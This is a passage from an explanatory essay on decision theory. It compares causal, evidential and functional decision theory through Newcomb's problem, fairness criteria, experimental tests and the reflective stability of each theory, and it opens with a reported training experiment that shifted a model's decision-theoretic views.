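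Another experiment from 2026 changed a model's views by training. Researchers had the model, Kimi K2.6, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. A lone defector earned 2 points and its partner lost 1. The model answered each problem sixteen times, and the researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other fifteen. They then reinforced each answer according to how far its score was above or below the average for all sixteen.

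If eight of the sixteen answers cooperate, the cooperators score about −0.07 each and the defectors about 1.07, so training strengthens defection. If all sixteen cooperate, each scores 1, which is also the average, so the reinforcement is zero, as it is when all sixteen defect. Subtracting the average thus removes the whole benefit of a cooperative policy and leaves only a defector's advantage over the cooperators in its own group.

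After this training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On DTBench, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce the effect cheaply and don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. But the experiment shows that a reward scheme can change a model's philosophical opinions along with its moves in a game. How the trainers calculate the reward can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) analyses agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, and finds that their behaviour reflects their own decision theory in some situations and the overseer's in others.

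### From "selected" to "rational"

If a disposition were rational because some process selects it, CDT would be rational for Kimi K2.6, and refusing blackmail would become irrational when the blackmailer's error rate rose from 0.09% to 0.11%. To avoid the conclusion about Kimi K2.6, FDT's defenders need a reason to prefer one selection process to another. They can accept the conclusion about blackmail, since FDT also recommends paying at the higher rate. Skyrms warns against treating the products of evolution as a standard. He says in his lecture that existing social contracts "are not altogether admirable" and that we can try to change them.

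Evolution might still explain some of the intuitions both sides rely on. Our ancestors lived among people who could often tell whether they would repay a favour, which may be why paying the driver in the desert feels right. Our ancestors never met a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion forecasts, which may be why taking Left feels insane. Neither explanation shows that the intuition is correct. If anything, each side has reason to trust its own intuitions less in cases unlike those our ancestors faced.

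The argument from selection also shifts from the success of an individual to the average success of her type. In the first model, a refuser who has just received a letter will have no children if she refuses. If she pays, she will have 99.9% as many as someone the blackmailer left alone. Even if she wanted only descendants, she would do better to pay. Refusers spread because of the other 99,910 in every 100,000, who never received a letter, and nothing she does now will affect them. The conclusion that she should refuse requires a further premise, that an individual should act as the type with the highest average success would. A critic of FDT can accept all of the biology and reject that premise.

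## Is there a fair and neutral test of which theory does better?

Evolution and training can reward almost any way of choosing if the payoffs are suitable, so success under them is weak evidence that a theory is correct. A better test would be fair to every theory and use a measure of success that both sides accept. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether Newcomb's problem is such a test.

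### The one-boxers' taunt

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that anyone who is good enough at predicting behaviour can arrange to reward irrational people, so the one-boxers' money doesn't show that they chose rationally. David Lewis, who also favoured taking both boxes, regretfully concluded in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers didn't have to accept this reply, and that the debate was therefore "a standoff".

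To convince evidential theorists, Lewis needed a case in which they could see the money going to people who made the choice that EDT condemns. Wells explains in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) why Lewis couldn't find one. If an evidential theorist is certain that people who make a particular choice will find a fortune, EDT recommends that choice. Unlike a two-boxer, she therefore can't know as she chooses that the money goes with the other choice.

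A functional decision theorist can be in that position, because she smokes in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get the fatal cancer, as do 1% of people without it. Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Smokers then average $11,000, because they get $1,000 worth of pleasure and a 1% chance of escaping a cancer that would cost them $1,000,000. Abstainers average $990,000. Two-boxers and one-boxers average the same amounts in Newcomb's problem. If an abstainer asks the functional decision theorist why she isn't rich, she will answer that smoking didn't give her the lesion. A two-boxer gives much the same answer about box B. Defenders of FDT therefore have to explain why this answer works in the smoking lesion problem but not in Newcomb's problem.

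### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. A two-boxer can say that Newcomb's predictor favours one-boxers in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, which Newcomb's predictor ignores.

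Greene makes a similar point about the slogan that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, and one who rewarded irrationality itself would pose a very different problem. Greene thinks causal theorists should accept that rational people end up poorer, without blaming the predictor to make that conclusion easier to accept.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair, informally, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. This excludes problems in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, or pays people now for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

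A footnote gives an example where their informal definition fails. Someone owns a copy of Fiona, their model FDT agent, and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, but Carl, who follows CDT, may win. The rule mentions only behaviour, yet it seems unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her results with Carl's in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

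Schwarz raises a more basic objection in his referee's report, printed in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he asks what kind of dependence the definition refers to. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's payoff depends partly on box contents she can't affect. If it is evidential, the smoking lesion can count as fair, since her smoking is evidence about her cancer, and abstainers do better in it. If the dependence runs through her decision function, the contents of box B depend on her behaviour but her cancer doesn't. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he considers it tailored to FDT.

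Taken literally, the word "only" would make even the umbrella case unfair, since whether the woman gets wet depends on the weather. A workable definition has to allow for luck that affects everyone equally. The two sides would then disagree about whether finding a full box B is that kind of luck.

### Miserable fathers

Schwarz's Procreation case shows that whether a test is fair depends on what counts as the agent's own behaviour. Under FDT, a man in this case should have children who will make him miserable, because his father probably followed FDT when facing the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the problem unfair because the son's existence depends on what his father did. But they count the twin prisoner's dilemma as a success for FDT, even though an agent's sentence there depends on what her twin did. If the twin's choice counts as the agent's own behaviour because both run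 the same function, then the father's choice counts as the son's for the same reason.

The reader who challenged Schwarz in 2019 replied differently. If the father faced exactly the same choice, then so did the grandfather, and so on back through the family. There must have been a first man whose father had not followed FDT. He had no reason to make himself miserable, so he would have stayed childless, leaving no descendants to face the problem.

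This is a good objection to a version of the case in which every man is certain, and correct, about his father. But Schwarz's man only has reason to believe that his father followed FDT, and the first man in the line could have had equally good evidence and been wrong. His mistake makes the problem unfair if Yudkowsky and Soares use "accurate beliefs" to mean true beliefs, but it may not if they mean beliefs that are right as often as the agent expects.

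Even if we accept the case, the score depends on whom we count. Suppose a miserable life with a son is worth 10, a happy childless one is worth 100, and not existing is worth 0. A family whose men follow FDT for twenty generations contains twenty lives worth 10 each. A family whose first man follows CDT contains one life worth 100. The average per man is ten times as high with CDT, but the family's total is twice as high with FDT. "Gets more utility" could refer to either the average or the total.

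### Testing a theory like a medicine

Greene proposes to treat decision theory as an experimental science, inspired by the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, knowing they would win a prize if a partner in another room gave the same answer. Standard game theory offers no reason to prefer either answer, and players who choose at random win half the time. Most people say heads and win more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, however they justify it. Greene would likewise judge decision theories by their results and work out the principles afterwards.

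An experimenter must change an independent variable, measure a dependent variable, and hold everything else steady. An agent who wrongly believed that her predictor was reliable might do badly because of that belief rather than her theory. Greene therefore imagines an experiment in which the agent's probabilities match the real chances and she has unlimited time to think. The experimenter then compares average results.

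The experimenter could change either the subjects' acts or their theories. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, if she assigns acts at random after the predictor has filled box B or left it empty, box B will be full equally often in the two groups, so those who take both boxes will average $1,000 more. If she instead assigns theories at random before the prediction, followers of a one-boxing theory will average $979,000 more than followers of a two-boxing theory. Greene thinks causal and functional theorists disagree about which of these experiments matters, not about how to define expected utility.

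Assigning theories also explains why smoking differs from two-boxing. If the experimenter assigns theories at random, the lesion will be equally common in every group, and followers of a theory that recommends smoking will get $1,000 more. The abstainers in the earlier calculation did better only because people without the lesion were more likely to abstain. So FDT does well in both experiments, which supports it better than the taunt alone, since the taunt would also have favoured abstaining.

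But the experimenter has to decide when to assign the treatment as well as what to assign. We can add two experiments to Greene's.

| What she assigns | When | Who averages more |
|---|---|---|
| An act | After the forecast | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| A theory | After the forecast | Followers of a two-boxing theory, by $1,000 |
| A theory | Before the forecast | Followers of a one-boxing theory, by $979,000 |
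| An act, by a binding contract that the predictor can read | Before the forecast | One-boxers, by $979,000 |

As with acts and dispositions, the result depends on whether the experiment starts before or after the forecast. Greene says an experiment on theories should start when the agent can adopt one. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it, and a two-boxing theory will do better by $1,000. Greene adds that an experiment starting before the agent's birth would test whatever produces agents, not the agent's own rationality. A functional theorist would still take one box if the forecast depended on her decision function, so FDT does better in Greene's experiment only if the forecast is made after the agent can adopt a theory.

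Greene also requires that the rewards in an experiment make no essential reference to the subject's theory. A demon that kills CDT's followers doesn't show that CDT is ineffective, just as poisoning every patient who takes a flu medicine doesn't show that the medicine is ineffective. The requirement resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of fairness. The game with Fiona's copy also meets Greene's requirement, since its penalty is for an act and not a theory. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

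We can't learn from the experiments which variable to choose. Greene describes an experiment that suits EDT, in which the experimenter leaves the forecast uncontrolled and records how much people who chose each act receive. Greene prefers to test theories because it would be odd if a person's rationality held her back, as bad luck or poor eyesight can. Parfit, as we saw, accepted that rationality sometimes does hold a person back. Someone who agrees with Parfit can grant all the results of Greene's experiment and still take both boxes.

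### Equal opportunities

Wells thinks a person's success is evidence of her rationality only if others had the same opportunities. In a case called Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed woman who takes only that box will nearly always end up far richer than a green-eyed woman who takes it together with a transparent box holding $1,000. Yet the blue-eyed woman could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells says the same of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who scans people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have gives people with that property better opportunities.

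Wells then looks for a test with equal opportunities in which EDT and CDT still recommend different choices. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which gets her nothing extra. Taking it for free is worth $1,000 on average, and buying it is worth −$2,000.

A predictor who knows what is in the box has also forecast whether she will buy it. He turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free. He turns the light off if it holds the bill and he expects her to buy it. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, an evidential theorist calculates these values:

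| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the evidential theorist looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees. For example, if the light is on, buying the box means that the predictor expected her to, in which case he would have left the light on only if the box held the cheque. She foresees that she would buy the box, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking. She then takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000 a game. A causal theorist looks, ignores the light, takes the box for free, and gains an average of $1,000. Both face the same coin toss, so Wells concludes that the evidential theorist is poorer because she chooses badly.

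Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a single problem in which this is true. He derives four problems from the example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. As Weatherson reported, part of the dispute is whether two people face the same problem if they expect to choose differently at the second step.

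Even if Wells is right, the game doesn't help us choose between CDT and FDT. A functional theorist would also take the box without paying, since the policy of doing so whatever the light shows is worth $1,000. No single choice could favour FDT over CDT if the agents' opportunities are equal in Wells's sense. Wells requires the agents to face the same circumstances equally often, where the circumstances include everything that their present acts can't causally affect. If the agents know how often each circumstance occurs, this requirement removes FDT's advantage, just as Schwarz's preferred test did.

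### Whose long run?

One-boxers deny that luck gives them better opportunities in Newcomb's problem. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019), Erica, a one-boxer, says that she makes her own opportunities by deciding to take one box. Chloe, a two-boxer, asks her to imagine playing many times. If Erica's choices don't cause the later forecasts, the predictor could make every forecast before the first game. All her boxes would then be in place before she chose anything.

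Chloe and Erica both want to judge a choice by its average earnings over many games, but they disagree about which games to use. The table applies Gallow's method to the figures used so far.

| | In the games a one-boxer would face | In the games a two-boxer would face |
|---|---|---|
| Average from box B alone | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Average from both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Erica and Chloe agree on all four numbers. Erica compares her $990,000 with Chloe's $11,000, while Chloe compares the two figures in each column and finds that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in either column.

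Erica is less confident when someone uses her argument against her. In an earlier round, another contestant, Fred, saw $100 in one transparent cup and $10 in another. He took only the $100 and won more than she did in that round. Her first cup was empty because the predictor had expected her to take both. Erica objects that she and Fred faced different choices because they had seen different things. Evidential theorists can defend Mary's bets on the Red Sox in the same way. A defender of FDT would let Fred compare himself with everyone who plays the game, whatever they have seen.

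Oesterheld has argued that CDT and EDT share no measure of performance. Erica's measure ranks choices exactly as EDT does, and Chloe's ranks them as CDT does in this problem. In Death in Damascus, however, neither option is acceptable by Chloe's measure, since whichever city the agent chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other. Gallow's Chloe eventually gives it up for a new version of CDT, according to which rational people are good at creating wealth but don't necessarily end up with more of it. Being good at creating wealth is a reasonable thing to value, but one-boxers can still reply that they wanted the money.

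Ahmed has also examined what two-boxers commit themselves to when they blame unequal opportunities. In a kind of story devised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man votes for one candidate of his own accord, but somebody was ready to force him to if he had seemed likely to vote for the other. Many philosophers say that the man had no opportunity to vote differently. Under the two-boxer's defence, however, we hold the forecast fixed when we ask what opportunities someone had. The forecast here was that the man would need no forcing, and with that held fixed he could have voted for the other candidate. So people who use the defence have to say that he did have the opportunity. A two-boxer can accept this, but the meaning of "opportunity" is still disputed, so the word can't serve as a neutral starting point.

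### A prize that neither theory considers

Weatherson gives a reason to doubt that we can avoid these disputes by adding up what agents earn over a whole game, whoever they are and whatever they see. In his game with the coin and the demon, an agent who follows EDT earns 42 on average. One who follows a version of CDT that Gallow has defended always says "Up" and earns 127. Most of the second agent's earnings come from a prize of 400, which she gets if the coin lands heads and the demon wrongly guesses tails.

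If the 400 is replaced with an unknown prize x, the causal agent earns (108 + x)/4 on average. The evidential agent still earns 42, because the demon never guesses wrongly about her when the coin lands heads. EDT therefore wins if x is below 60. But the two theories disagree only about what to say after tails, when x is irrelevant under both, so changing an irrelevant prize can reverse the verdict on which theory chooses better. Weatherson concludes that EDT's defenders can't coherently argue for it on the grounds that its followers end up richer. He thinks the same is probably true of any theory that judges a choice only by what can still follow from it.

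Weatherson makes an exception for theories like FDT, which he doesn't try to refute here. A functional agent would take x into account. She would say "Up" after tails if x was above 60 and "Down" if it was below, so she would earn at least as much as either rival. A functional theorist can therefore use the whole-game average consistently. But she is trying to maximise that average, so her coming first won't surprise anyone who rejects that aim.

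Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend the complaint to arguments from success in general. They argue that we can't choose between CDT, EDT and "logical" theories such as FDT just by asking which gets the most utility, as people often suggest. In their view, "winning" either allows a very wide range of theories or substitutes a different goal for the one we care about. For instance, many different sets of beliefs and rules satisfy the requirement that an agent never choose something certain to leave her worse off than an alternative. If we instead trust whatever has worked in the past, we need a reason to think the future will be similar. They conclude that some principles of rationality have to appeal to us directly, without any proof that following them leads to success.

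One commenter objected that nobody believes avoiding guaranteed losses is enough to determine what to do. That is probably right about most people, but we still need a measure that is enough. Another defended talk of winning because it draws attention to how a choice can prevent the situation in which one would make it, which ordinary payoff tables omit. This fairly describes what FDT's followers gain from refusing blackmail, but calling it winning gives someone who already holds the letter no new reason to refuse.

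### Theories that recommend themselves

If no outside measure is neutral, we might judge each theory by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that its followers never want to switch to another theory in such problems. We have seen that a causal theorist would rewrite her own rule before a predictor's scan. Wells finds a similar fault in EDT, since an evidential theorist about to play Newcomb Coin Toss would bind herself to follow CDT if she could. Wells allows that abandoning one's theory can be sensible for someone who expects to become irrational, lose information or change her values. But this player expects none of these things and still wants to stop following EDT.

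A theory has a real defect if its followers would give something up to be rid of it while their beliefs and aims stay the same. But passing this test proves little. Suppose an agent must choose among alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory. If she already follows the alphabetical theory, which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, she will choose to keep it.

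FDT also passes only if the test is restricted to fair problems. If a mind reader is about to fine everyone who follows FDT, a functional theorist will want to follow something else. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably exclude this case, because someone could punish the followers of any theory. But they then need a definition of fairness before they can say in what sense FDT is stable, and FDT's critics don't accept theirs.

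### Agreement about cases

Philosophers also test theories against examples in which the right choice seems obvious. Ahmed devised one that Yudkowsky and Soares use against CDT. In Death in Damascus, the agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death can't predict. She values surviving at $1,000,000, and she has an even chance of it if she lets the coin choose her city. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a causal theorist will refuse to buy the coin because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, and so thinks she already has at least an even chance in whichever city looks safer. They call this refusal "wildly irrational". Greene's experiment on theories also favours buying the coin, since half the buyers survive and nearly everyone else dies.

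Most readers will want the coin. But Schwarz says most causal theorists wouldn't agree that CDT gets such cases wrong, and he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. He suspects Ahmed would say the same about EDT. Greene suggests a way to spell out CDT so that it recommends the coin. If the agent has no reason to prefer either city, she must break the tie somehow, and she can compare a predictable method of breaking it with an unpredictable one. So a case that looks like a clear refutation of a theory may only lead defenders to restate the theory.

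Clifton and DiGiovanni object to using intuitions about cases at all if we mean to judge acts by their consequences. An intuition can be evidence about what an act will lead to, but in these cases we already know the consequences. Treating the intuition as a further test gives weight to something other than consequences. This objection applies equally to people who reject FDT because of Bomb and people who accept it because of the hitchhiker.

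Yudkowsky and Soares admit that refusing a blackmailer after his letter has arrived is odd advice, and that someone might take this intuition as a sign that FDT will lose in some fair test nobody has thought of yet. They answer that FDT seems odd only because its followers appear to think they can control the past, and that a causal theorist in a deterministic world has just as much trouble explaining how she controls her own acts. Their answer may remove one reason for calling FDT deluded, but it doesn't make paying Omega seem more sensible to a person who has seen the coin.

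The experts are also divided. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* quotes an older survey of 931 philosophers, in which 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one, and the rest gave another answer. Among the 31 specialists in decision theory, 19 favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. Even a unanimous vote for one box wouldn't have settled much about FDT, because the question was about Newcomb's problem in general, and evidential theorists also one-box when they can't see whether the million is there. To learn which standpoint they take, researchers would have to ask people what they would do after seeing the million.
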